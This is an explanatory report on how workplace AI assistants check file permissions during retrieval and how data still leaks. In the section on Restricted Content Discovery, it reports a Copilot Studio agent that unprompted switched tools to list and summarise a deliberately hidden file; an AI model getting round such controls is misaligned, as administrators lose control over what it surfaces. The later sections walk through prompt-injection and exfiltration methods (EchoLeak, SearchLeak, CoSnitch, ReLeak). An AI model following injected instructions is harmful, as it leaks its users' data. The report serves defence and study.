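# Permission-aware retrieval in AI assistants, and leakage through summaries, caches, shared context and inference

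## How does an assistant search an organisation's files, and what do its permission checks promise?

A workplace AI assistant answers employees' questions from their organisation's own files, emails, chats and calendars. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. These assistants typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Few organisations let everyone read everything, so vendors tie the search to the files' existing permissions. Permission-aware retrieval gives the model only passages from files the asker may open.

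An invented company, used here as an example, plans to close its Leeds office. Only five people, including the head of HR and a director, may open the plan. Dana works in Leeds and is not one of them. She asks the company's assistant what is happening with the Leeds office next year.

### From files to an answer

Most of the work behind Dana's answer happens before she asks. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, software copies files out of the systems where staff keep them, cleans the text and cuts it into passages. A second model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. A database stores the results. The software indexes the closure plan in the same way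 as the canteen menu, unless an administrator has excluded the site that holds it.

Copilot uses one index for the whole organisation, which Microsoft builds from text files in SharePoint, its file-sharing system, and another for each user, built from that person's mailbox and the documents they work with. New files on a SharePoint site that at least two people can reach enter the organisation's index daily. Edits to files already indexed appear there immediately.

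When Dana presses return, the assistant converts her question into an embedding too, and the database returns the passages with the closest embeddings. A search for an email praising a vendor can therefore find one that contains "amazed" but never "praise". Copilot combines this with keyword matching and signals about whom the user works with. The software then puts the question and the best passages in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. The model composes an answer from those passages and what it learned in training.

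Newer systems repeat this loop several times. The system in *AgenticRAG* (2026) gives the model tools to search a company's files, find text inside them and open them, while keeping the files' access controls. Checking permissions only on the first search would not be enough in such a system, since a later step can open a whole document.

Ranking measures how well a passage fits the question, not whether Dana may read it. The closure plan would probably come top of her results, because no other file matches her question so closely. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested this with three made-up departments (finance, engineering and legal) that shared a store of 300 documents. In each of 300 queries, a user from one department asked about another's material. With no permission check, 98 to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage. Because the queries deliberately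 sought forbidden material, the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary work would turn it up, but it does show that good search alone gives no protection.

Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition as a set. For a user *u* and a query *q*, the search may return only

{ *d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where *d* is a document, θ is the minimum relevance score, and P is the organisation's access policy. Software can apply the second half before it ranks anything (pre-filtering) or remove forbidden passages from the results afterwards (post-filtering). OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, documents both. Either way the removal has to happen before the model reads the passages.

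### Permission lists and their copies

The policy P usually comes from access control lists (ACLs). A file's ACL lists the people and groups who may open it. Groups can contain other groups, and files can inherit permissions. In SharePoint, a file takes its permissions from its folder, the folder from its library and the library from its site, unless someone has given the item its own permissions. To decide whether Dana may open a file, software therefore has to combine lists from several levels and look up every group she belongs to.

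A tenant is a coarser unit, one customer organisation among several that share the same software and storage. Separating tenants keeps one company's files out of the assistant's answers to another, but it doesn't help in the Leeds case because Dana and the five planners work for the same company.

A search index generally holds its own copy of the files' permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes building such an index for a customer that wanted briefings for several user groups, written from highly sensitive documents. The engineers' program read each file's permissions, worked out the inherited ones, converted every person and group to a permanent ID, because email addresses change, and stored the IDs in the index beside the text. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, filters by passage, so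 each passage must carry its file's list of IDs. When someone asks a question, the service Microsoft describes takes their ID from a sign-in token, looks up their groups and builds a filter that returns only passages listing their ID or at least one of their groups.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists other designs: separate indexes for separate permission groups, gateways that check authorisation outside the database, and more recent attempts to build the policy into the embeddings. But filtering against copied permission lists is common, and the copying is its weak point.

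Suppose the plan began in a folder that all Leeds staff could open. The head of HR notices and removes the Leeds group from the folder. Dana can no longer open the plan in SharePoint, but the index still lists her group on every passage, so the assistant will go on quoting the plan to her. How long this lasts depends on what changed. According to Microsoft, the Azure indexer detects a permission change on its next run if the file has its own permissions. If the file inherits its permissions from a folder, library or site, the indexer does not detect a change there until an administrator orders a resynchronisation. This is a problem because restricting the folder is the sensible fix. In the briefing project, the customer knew about the delay and accepted it.

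The copy can also be wrong from the start. The Azure indexer does not support sharing links that work for everyone in the organisation. The index supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce entries beyond that. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if the calling application used a service key and sent no user token. Microsoft fixed this in November 2025, and the service now withholds protected files when the token is missing.

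Amazon's approach shortens the delay. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a two-stage check for its managed knowledge bases. The service first filters documents by the access control lists (ACLs) from its last crawl of SharePoint, then checks with SharePoint whether the user still has access to each remaining document. A change typically takes about two minutes to show. Someone newly added to a list would presumably still have to wait for the next crawl, but that error hides a file instead of exposing one. AWS warns that "ACL awareness is not authorization", because the service does not verify who is asking. It relies on the email address supplied by the customer's application, so if that address is wrong, the service applies the wrong person's permissions.

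### Labels and data loss prevention

Two further controls are attached to the content itself, whoever is asking. A sensitivity label is a mark such as "confidential" on a file or email that other software is meant to act on. In Microsoft's products, a label can also encrypt the file. Microsoft says Copilot will then summarise it only for a user who has the right both to view it and to extract text from it. A person may therefore be able to read a document on screen but get nothing about it from the assistant.

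Data loss prevention (DLP) rules block software from processing or sending content that is marked as sensitive or recognisably so. An administrator can write a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled "highly confidential". In February 2026 Microsoft announced that such rules would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, with the rollout to begin in mid-April (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). This is a strong measure for protecting the closure plan, but the five planners also lose the assistant's help with it.

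Both controls depend on someone having applied the label and on the software obeying it. The software did not always do so in early 2026, when Copilot Chat processed emails labelled confidential, a fault users raised on Microsoft's help forum (Microsoft Q&A, 2026). Labels also cover less than people might expect. According to Microsoft, the label on a meeting invitation applies to the body but not to the date, time or recipients, so a question about Monday's meetings returns those details without any label.

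DLP has a more basic limit. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Microsoft researchers, points out that DLP tools look for patterns and cannot determine whether a model's response to a particular person came from material closed to that person. The paper is discussing models trained on company data, but the point also applies to an answer such as "the Leeds team moves out in March", which looks nothing like a bank account number or a health record.

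### What the promise covers

Microsoft says that Copilot surfaces only data to which the individual user has "at least view permissions". The promise of permission-aware retrieval is that every passage the assistant uses comes from a file the user has permission to open.

Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may repeat anything it reads, so they check permissions before any passage reaches the model, where clever wording cannot change the result. They tried 90 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content the assistant reads and follows as if its user had given them. In their test, the attacker could also put such instructions in the query. None got a forbidden passage past the filter. This guarantee depends on stated conditions: the sign-in system identifies the right user, the ownership marks on the documents are correct, and the database applies the filter faithfully.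 *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on similar assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data.

Even when all the conditions are met, the checks promise only to control access to files. The access list on the plan doesn't cover traces of the Leeds closure in other documents, and there may be a dozen of those. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, warns that language models can infer sensitive information from fragments that look harmless, or get round document-level permissions by combining several documents.

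The permission check also covers only the person asking, even though other people may read the answer. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant use only content that everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to see. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant would then check Bob's permissions as well as hers.

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or caches, or anything the model learned in training. The training exclusion matters if a company has trained a model further on its own documents. A model trained on HR files could reveal their contents to Dana without searching, so Bhatt and colleagues would give such a model only to people who may open every document used to train it.

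### How Dana could still find out

Here are six routes by which Dana could learn of the closure:

- One of the planners saves the cost spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open, a case of oversharing, which means files being open to more people than their owners intended.
- She searches for "Leeds closure", and a ranking score shifts because a hidden file matches, which makes the score a side channel, a signal that reveals hidden data without showing it.
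- A director asked much the same question yesterday, and the assistant gives Dana the stored answer from its semantic cache, a store of past answers that it reuses for similar questions.
- The assistant writes a weekly digest for managers that draws on the plan, and saves this derived text as a new file that Dana can open.
- The head of HR puts a question to the assistant in a group chat that Dana is in, and the search runs with the head of HR's permissions.
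- Dana asks for recent news about the office, and from a lease notice, a list of frozen vacancies and some calendar entries, all open to her, the assistant concludes that Leeds is closing.

The promise holds in all these cases, because the search never gives the model a passage from a file that the person asking is not allowed to open. A stale permission list is different because it makes the check itself fail.

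The intent of the person who receives the information also matters. A leak can be accidental, as when Dana asks about booking a desk for next spring and the answer mentions that there will be no desks. Software that watches for suspicious questions would not flag hers. A curious insider who has heard a rumour may keep rephrasing her question while staying within her own permissions. An outside attacker has no account and has to work through someone who does, for instance by emailing the director hidden instructions that the director's assistant may follow when it drafts a reply. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in which a project's revenue of $7 million leaves the company as a suggestion to meet on 7 May. The victim can read the draft before sending it and see nothing wrong.

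Researchers have paid much more attention to outsiders than to people in Dana's position. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 47 assume an external attacker who cannot see inside the system, and 39 assume someone who plants malicious documents in the collection. Only 16 model an authorised user. In 51 papers the attacker gets a single query, and in only 11 can the attacker adjust each question to the previous answer, as an employee checking a rumour would.

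## What have workplace assistants leaked so far?

Most of the well-documented leaks from workplace assistants are demonstrations by security researchers, who showed they could extract data, reported the flaw to the vendor, and published their findings around the time the vendor fixed it. Confirmed exposures of real companies' data are harder to find, and the people who describe them rarely name the company or say what anyone read. Nearly all the published cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, but that is only weak evidence that it leaks more than its competitors, because many companies use it and researchers study it closely.

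As far as anyone has reported, the assistants in these cases used only material that their users could already open, so the permission check itself seems to have worked. The problems came from permissions that were too loose, extra controls that did less than administrators expected, and outsiders who got an assistant to act for them.

### Files that were open all along

In November 2024 Business Insider reported that some companies had switched on Copilot and then found that ordinary employees could use it to read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR documents. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024), which reproduces part of the article, the companies' own settings caused the problem. Some IT departments, for example, had given everyone access to the HR software because that was easier than choosing the right people. An unnamed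 Microsoft employee who knew of the customers' complaints said, "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails." Microsoft published tools and a guide for finding overshared files and restricting access to them. Some corporate customers delayed their deployments, according to Best of AI's *Microsoft's Copilot has an oversharing problem* (2024), a summary of the same story.

This is the closest thing to a publicly confirmed exposure through oversharing, though much of the account depends on one anonymous employee. The exposures were probably real, since Microsoft is unlikely to have written a guide to a problem its customers didn't have. But nobody has published how many companies were affected or what employees did with the information they read.

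Administrators had anticipated the problem. In *23rd August 2024*, a post on his blog, Willison (2024) linked to a report that large companies were holding Copilot back because their file permissions weren't ready for it. He called this concern much more banal than prompt injection. The report quoted Jack Berkowitz of Securiti, which sells data-governance software, so it too came partly from a source with a commercial interest.

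On 1 December 2026 Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm, posted a TikTok sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but Fortune asked security people whether such things happen. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Michael Bargury said his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and raised $125 million in August 2026. He is in a position to know, but he didn't name any of the companies affected or say how many cases there were.

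Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view. For oversharing, that is accurate. But as John explains, people have permission to view a lot, through sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks of a Copilot rollout.

Bargury replies that permission systems were never the only protection. Their designers assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". An employee might be able to open thousands of badly shared files, but finding the interesting one could take days of clicking through folders, so almost nobody bothered. Tedious searching doesn't deter an agent, so the same loose permissions now expose much more.

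Employees could already search SharePoint by keyword, as Slashdot's readers pointed out, and one of them recalled similar trouble with Delve, an older Microsoft tool. If one of the Leeds planners left the cost spreadsheet in an open folder, Dana could find it by typing "Leeds closure" into the ordinary search box. Search by meaning helps curious employees because they no longer have to guess the right words. The larger change is that an assistant can turn up a secret for people who weren't looking for it, because it searches on their behalf during unrelated tasks. Brenda asked about her goals, and Dana might ask for help planning next year's training budget and get a draft that assumes the office shuts in March.

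Some Slashdot readers argued that a company which opens its HR files to everyone has already failed, whatever software then finds them. Others replied that a tool which makes an old mistake much easier to exploit is part of the problem. Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about blame. Either way, the permanent fix is to correct the permissions. The practical dispute is about what to do first, because a large organisation may have a decade of sharing links to review and its managers want the assistant now. Many administrators therefore leave the permissions as they are and try to keep the assistant away from sensitive material.

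### Controls that did less than administrators expected

A data loss prevention (DLP) rule can keep anything labelled "confidential" away from Copilot. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules. Items in other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft acknowledged the fault, tracked as service advisory CW1226324, which makes this the best-confirmed case of an assistant processing real customers' protected content.

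The main dates come from Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and from The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's log of alerts:

- **21 January 2026.** The fault dates back at least this far. Office365ITPros gives this as the day customers first reported it. The Stack found it unclear whether the date marks the first reports or the update that broke the rule.
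- **3 February.** Microsoft issued its first alert. Within three hours it had identified a "code issue" and begun to deploy a fix.
- **10 February.** Microsoft told customers that the fix was rolling out. Around the same time it added 21 January to the log as the starting date.
- **Mid-February.** BleepingComputer, a security news site, published the first press report, two weeks after the alert.
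- **18 February.** Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users.
- **19 February.** The fix had still not reached every customer. Microsoft expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

Counting from 21 January, Microsoft took nearly two weeks to log the fault, which lasted more than four weeks for some customers. Few people noticed the first alert, perhaps because it said Copilot chat was "improperly summarizing email messages", which could describe a badly written summary. An administrator would have had to read further to learn that a rule protecting confidential mail was not working. The fault affected Office365ITPros's own organisation, but its writer learned of it only from a reader's comment.

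Microsoft told several outlets, including The Stack and ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*), that the affected emails were ones users had written, in their own folders, and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If that is right, Copilot quoted people's own confidential emails back to them when they asked about a project, and nobody learned a colleague's secret directly from the fault.

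A DLP rule controls more than who can see an email. The organisation had decided that this content should not go through the assistant. Once Copilot has summarised a confidential email, the email's words may turn up without the label in a draft report or a reply to someone else. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is hard to accept as written, because the policies still existed as settings but the software was not applying them. The Stack asked whether Copilot had moved data out of organisations, and whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside them. Microsoft did not answer, and its later statement addresses only the second question. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* noted that Microsoft also did not say how many organisations or people the fault affected. The only hint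 is the incident's "advisory" tag, which usually means a limited scope.

Tony Redmond, who runs the Office 365 for IT Pros book series, told The Stack that labels and DLP rules were not bad in themselves, since a bug had stopped them working as expected. In a test published on the Office365ITPros site after the fix, the tester sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. Even when the rule works, Copilot therefore confirms that a matching email exists, though this hardly matters when the user wrote the email.

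The same article recommended Restricted Content Discovery as a second control for keeping sensitive sites out of Copilot. When an administrator turns it on for a SharePoint site, the site's files stop appearing in company-wide search and in Copilot, but their permissions don't change. Consultants often suggest it as a stopgap for sites with messy permissions.

In November 2026, Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov tested the limits of Restricted Content Discovery, as described in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026). They switched the control on for a site with two Word documents, then used an account with full access to the files to search for a distinctive keyword in one of them. When they searched from outside the site, SharePoint search, Copilot Chat and Copilot Search found nothing. Searching from within the site did find the file, as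 Microsoft's documentation says it will.

Then they asked an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, what it could find about the keyword. They had given the agent the site as a source of knowledge. Its keyword search, its search by meaning and several variations all found nothing. Without being told to try another route, the agent switched to a tool that filters files by properties such as date, and used it to list everything on the site. The list included the hidden document, which the agent analysed and summarised with citations.

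This was a demonstration, and it exposed nothing that the account holder couldn't already open. Heil and Microsoft both say that the control limits discovery and was never meant to decide who has access. The testers used two documents in one organisation, and did not try it with a broad group of ordinary users or with a published agent. It is unclear whether Microsoft intends the behaviour.

Still, the test is directly relevant to the stopgap. When an administrator hides a site that is open to all staff, its files remain open to all staff until the cleanup is done. If the Leeds cost spreadsheet were on such a site, Copilot Chat would no longer find it for Dana, but an agent working for her might, provided its maker had connected it to the site. Heil suggests correcting the permissions first and using a separate SharePoint setting to limit who can enter sites that must stay closed in the meantime.

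### Outsiders who borrow an employee's access

Prompt injection lets someone without an account get past the permission check, because the outsider's instructions run with an employee's permissions.

Suppose a competitor emails the director who is planning the Leeds closure, and the email contains hidden instructions to look for restructuring plans. Copilot indexes the whole mailbox, so it can find the email even if the director never reads it. When the director later asks Copilot an ordinary question, the search returns the competitor's email. The model cannot reliably tell which text in its context comes from its user. If it follows the hidden instructions, it searches for restructuring plans. The search uses the director's permissions, so the closure plan passes the permission check.

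The attacker still has to get the data out, usually through a feature that contacts another computer automatically. When a browser displays an image, it requests the image from a web address, and that address can contain information. If the assistant's answer includes an image whose address contains a few words of the closure plan, the browser can send those words out as soon as the answer appears on the director's screen.

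Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, was an early case. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in a company's Slack could post instructions in a public channel and have the assistant follow them while answering a colleague. If the colleague asked about something in a private channel, the answer could include a link that, when clicked, would send the private text to the attacker, even if the attacker had no access to that channel. The Black Hat security conference that month also featured attacks on Copilot, and Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, argued that the problem was not limited to one company.

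An attacker needed no account to exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot reported in June 2025. Researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Copilot send out anything in its context without any particular action by the victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. They called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study, describes a chain of several bypasses, including one that got past the classifier Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions.

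SearchLeak, which Varonis Threat Labs disclosed in June 2026, required the victim to click a genuine Microsoft link. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search with the attacker's question already filled in, and Copilot ran it with the victim's access. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) explains why two safeguards did not help. Microsoft's software neutralised dangerous output only after the model had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. The browser's rules allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, which would fetch an outside image on request. The most urgent targets were emailed one-time login codes and password-reset links, which stay valid for several minutes.

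CoSnitch, which Varonis published in August 2026, was an attack on Microsoft's general Copilot site, where people can connect their own Gmail and Google Drive. It fits a list of workplace leaks less well than the others. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers asked Copilot to do things it would refuse, then asked why. They learned a little more about the guardrails from each explanation, until they could build a link that ran their instructions. They also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary of the page, and that these would remain even if the user changed their password.

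The most recent case is *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, which describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It came from Cato Networks, where many of the people who had found EchoLeak now worked. Cato had bought their company, Aim Security, in September 2025. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that all three attacks began with an unread email and differed in how the data got out. One used an image and Bing, as SearchLeak had. In another, Copilot saved an Office document or PDF containing a link, which Microsoft's own background processing later followed. The last used the part of Copilot that runs program code, which the researchers connected to the internet even though it is supposed to have no connection.

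| Attack | Found by | What an attacker could reach | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (August 2024) | PromptArmor | Private-channel text the victim could read | August 2024 | Slack had no evidence of any |
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Aim Labs | Anything in Copilot's context | May 2025 | None known |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Varonis | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files the victim could open | By June 2026 | Microsoft had no evidence of any |
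| CoSnitch (August 2026) | Varonis | What users had shared with Copilot, plus email, files and calendars if connected | Mid-August 2026 | Varonis found none |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Cato AI Labs | Work emails, chats and files available to Copilot | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |

All five were demonstrations, but the flaws were real, since the vendors changed their software in response. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same patch dates for ReLeak as Faisal does. On the industry's usual 0-to-10 scale, severity scores ranged from 6.5 for SearchLeak, which needed a click, to 9.3 for EchoLeak. The scores measure how bad an attack could be, whether or not anyone has carried it out.

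"No known exploitation" is only partly reassuring. The security companies that found these flaws and the vendors are best placed to notice an attack, but the attacks leave little for a victim to see. In SearchLeak, Bing's servers sent the final request, so a company watching its own network would have seen only a browser connecting to Bing. Varonis advises customers to look for odd Copilot search links and unusual requests to Bing's image service, so traces do exist, but nobody has said how many companies have looked for them.

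The flaws also stayed open for months after they were reported, and an attacker who found them independently could have exploited them in that time. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, eight months before the fix. Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the personal version of Copilot, took from August 2025 to January 2026 to fix. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft took about three months to fix the last two.

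Each fix seems to have closed only one route for leaking data. Cato argues that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against injected prompts blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. "Too little progress has been made", its researchers wrote. Cato sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to be pessimistic, but the sequence of attacks supports its view. Varonis got data out through Bing in June, and Cato also found a working Bing route later that summer. Cato's other two routes used Copilot's newer abilities to save files and run code.

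Oversharing makes these leaks worse because a successful injection reaches whatever the victim may open, as Underhill (2026) also reported in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. If only five people can open the closure plan, the attacker has to reach one of them, whereas an email to any employee is enough to get a cost spreadsheet that is open to everyone. Correcting permissions doesn't stop an injection, but it reduces what the attacker gets, which is why Varonis recommends it.

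### What goes unreported

No one has published a count of accidental leaks, but a July 2026 survey measured how worried companies are about confidential data. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed security leaders and found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over such fears (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*). Of those organisations, 73%, or about half of all those surveyed, said one reason was that the AI could surface confidential information from inside the company.

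The figure deserves caution because CoreView benefits from the worry and Palmer's account gives no sample size. It also combines delaying with cancelling, which are very different decisions. CoreView traced much of the hesitation to earlier security incidents with Microsoft 365, but it linked those incidents to missing basics such as extra sign-in checks for administrators, not to Copilot showing someone the wrong file. The survey is decent evidence that security leaders distrust their own permissions, but it doesn't measure how often an assistant has exposed something.

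Accidental leaks stay hidden for ordinary reasons. An employee who comes across the chief executive's email has little to gain by mentioning it. In 2024, a Slashdot reader answered the claim that loose permissions had done no harm before Copilot by suggesting that people may have been reading those emails for years and keeping quiet. If the employee does report it, the company corrects the permission and has no obvious reason to tell the press. Employees won't even recognise some leaks, because an answer that the assistant reuses from a cache or pieces together from harmless files looks like any other answer.

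Vendors publish only a little more than their customers do. In its public notice on CoSnitch, Microsoft said that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that users needed to do nothing. Its notice for another 2026 flaw, in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat, uses the same wording, names the general type of programming error, and gives its purpose as "further transparency". Customers can learn from such notices that a flaw existed, but they have to investigate for themselves whether anyone used it against them.

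That investigation would normally start with the audit log, which records who opened which file and when, but the log may be incomplete. According to heise's *AI assistant*, Copilot sometimes failed to log its access to documents that users asked it to summarise. Heise reported that Microsoft had known about this for months and had kept quiet. A company may therefore be unable to establish who received summaries of which files during that period.

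## Does it matter whether permissions are checked before or after the search?

A safe search returns only relevant passages that the asker may open. The order in which the software checks relevance and permission matters because a search engine returns only the best few relevant passages, perhaps ten. If it returned all of them, either order would give the same result.

Let *T*(*D*) be the ten best-ranked passages in a collection *D*, and *P*(*D*) the passages in *D* that Dana may open. Pre-filtering gives the model *T*(*P*(*D*)), the ten best of the permitted passages. Post-filtering gives it *P*(*T*(*D*)), the permitted ones among the ten best overall. If both use the same permission data and the same scores, pre-filtering returns every passage that post-filtering does, because a permitted passage in the overall top ten must also be in the top ten of the permitted passages. Post-filtering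 therefore gives the model no extra passages and may give it fewer.

Neither condition reliably holds. A post-filter can use fresher permissions than a pre-filter, and the scores may depend on files that Dana can't open.

### Four places for the check

The strictest design gives each permission group its own index. The closure plan goes into the planners' index and the canteen menu into everyone's. When Dana asks a question, the assistant searches only her groups' indexes and merges the results, so the plan cannot affect her search. But a file could be shared with any of 1,023 combinations of just ten groups, so the software must either build an index for every combination in use or store a copy of a shared file in each group's index. pg_trickle, a project that extends the PostgreSQL database, calls keeping one table of embeddings per tenant an "operational nightmare at scale", and a large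 company may have more permission groups than a software vendor has tenants.

Pre-filtering keeps one index and narrows each search. Microsoft's briefing project did this by storing the IDs of permitted people and groups beside every passage. An example application from Auth0, which sells sign-in and permission software, instead queries a permission service for the expense reports a manager may read, then passes that list to the vector search as a filter. This works well for a few hundred reports, but a director who can open 200,000 files would need a list of 200,000 entries.

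Strict filters can also make a vector search miss relevant passages. Large vector databases link similar passages and follow the links towards the best match, instead of comparing the question with every passage. If Dana may open only one passage in a thousand, most links lead to forbidden passages. Software that ignores those links may never reach some permitted passages, but following them means extra work on data she can't see. When the permitted set is small, comparing the question with every passage in it is often simplest.

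Post-filtering searches everything, checks the user's permission on each candidate and passes only the permitted ones to the model. OpenFGA calls this the most common approach and says it works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates. Its software can check permissions for a batch of candidates in one request.

The last option lets the model read all the search results and removes forbidden material from the finished answer. Auth0 calls this a common mistake, because the model has already received the text. The filter must also recognise restricted facts after the model has reworded them. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that deleted any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matched a protected document. It stopped all long verbatim copying. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden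 facts from a small open model, compared with 60.0% without the filter. With a single question, the attacker recovered only 3.3%, so a one-question test would have made the filter look almost completely effective.

Some of the 48.3% was probably general knowledge, because the test documents came from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the attacker still recovered 22.5% of the facts when the researchers added a permission check before the model read anything. The gap between the two figures is still large.

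The software must also hold an answer back until it has checked it, which Microsoft's did not do in the SearchLeak case.

| Design | Storage | Speed | Completeness | When a withdrawn permission takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Extra copies of shared files | Slower for people in many groups | Depends on merging results well | When the software moves the file |
| Pre-filtering | One index, plus permission lists | Often fast, slower with very long lists | Good, but strict filters can cause misses | At the next update of the copied lists, or at once with a live list |
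| Post-filtering | One index | One check per candidate | Can fall short | At once, if the check goes to the original system |
| Filtering the answer | One index | The user waits for the whole answer | Leaves gaps in the text | Depends on the permission data the filter uses |

### Eight forbidden hits out of ten

Dana's question about the Leeds office closely matches the planners' own files. A search over everything might return this:

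| Rank | File | Can Dana open it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds closure plan | No |
| 2 | Closure cost spreadsheet | No |
| 3 | Board paper on the closure | No |
| 4 | Staff consultation timetable | No |
| 5 | Leeds office newsletter | Yes |
| 6 | Redundancy estimates | No |
| 7 | Minutes of the planning group | No |
| 8 | Draft announcement to staff | No |
| 9 | Lease notice | Yes |
| 10 | Notes on talks with the landlord | No |

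After post-filtering, only the newsletter and the lease notice remain. The list of frozen vacancies ranks 14th, so it never becomes a candidate, even though Dana has permission to open it. Pre-filtering would have found it, along with seven other permitted files.

The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates. If Dana can open two in ten, the software needs about fifty candidates to end up with ten, and has to check permissions on all fifty. But the share a person can open varies by question, and is lowest for sensitive subjects, because the restricted files are the best matches. A search that fetches a fixed number of candidates will therefore do well on most questions and badly on a few.

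*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a paper on permissions for an assistant's stored memories, compared the two orders. A post-filter with a 20-item window found as much relevant, permitted material as checking first in every test history. Each history contained only eight distractors, however, so the window always had room left for the relevant, permitted items. Searching with no permission check put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. It also lowered recall at five, the share of relevant permitted items that appear in the first five results, by 0.298 compared with checking first, presumably because forbidden items took up places. Keeping each session's memories apart, which resembles using separate indexes, lowered recall at five by 0.233.

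A fuller list has a drawback for the company, because pre-filtering gives the assistant both the lease notice and the frozen vacancies, which are clues to the closure.

### The case for checking late

A post-filter can check permissions in the system that owns the file, so it doesn't have to wait for copied permissions to update. Once the head of HR has removed the Leeds group from the plan's folder, SharePoint blocks Dana's next request. A live check would also respect the organisation-wide sharing links that Microsoft's Azure indexer misses. Newly granted access takes effect immediately too, because the search already covers the whole collection.

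These checks take little work for twenty candidates, but the original system has to answer quickly every time. If SharePoint is slow or unavailable, the assistant must either withhold the passages or rely on an old copy of the permissions, and withholding them is safer.

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post, argues that authorisation should shape the search itself so that the model never sees data it may not use. Filtering the results after the search, but before the model reads them, also achieves that. The post's approach also protects against a filter that fails or that a developer forgets, because forbidden passages never leave the database.

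An organisation can check permissions both before and after the search, as Amazon's two-stage check does. The first check uses copied permission lists to remove most forbidden files before they can crowd out permitted ones. The second checks live permissions to catch any withdrawn since the last copy. For a company whose files stay in SharePoint, this seems better than either check alone.

### What the comparisons counted

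Liu and colleagues report, from Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), that fetching passages and then checking permissions exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. Their appendix describes this figure as the rate at which unauthorised passages were retrieved. It gives two lower rates for answers that leaked something, 41.3% and 29.5%, both based on matching keywords in the answers, and does not explain why they differ. All three rates fell to zero when permissions were checked first.

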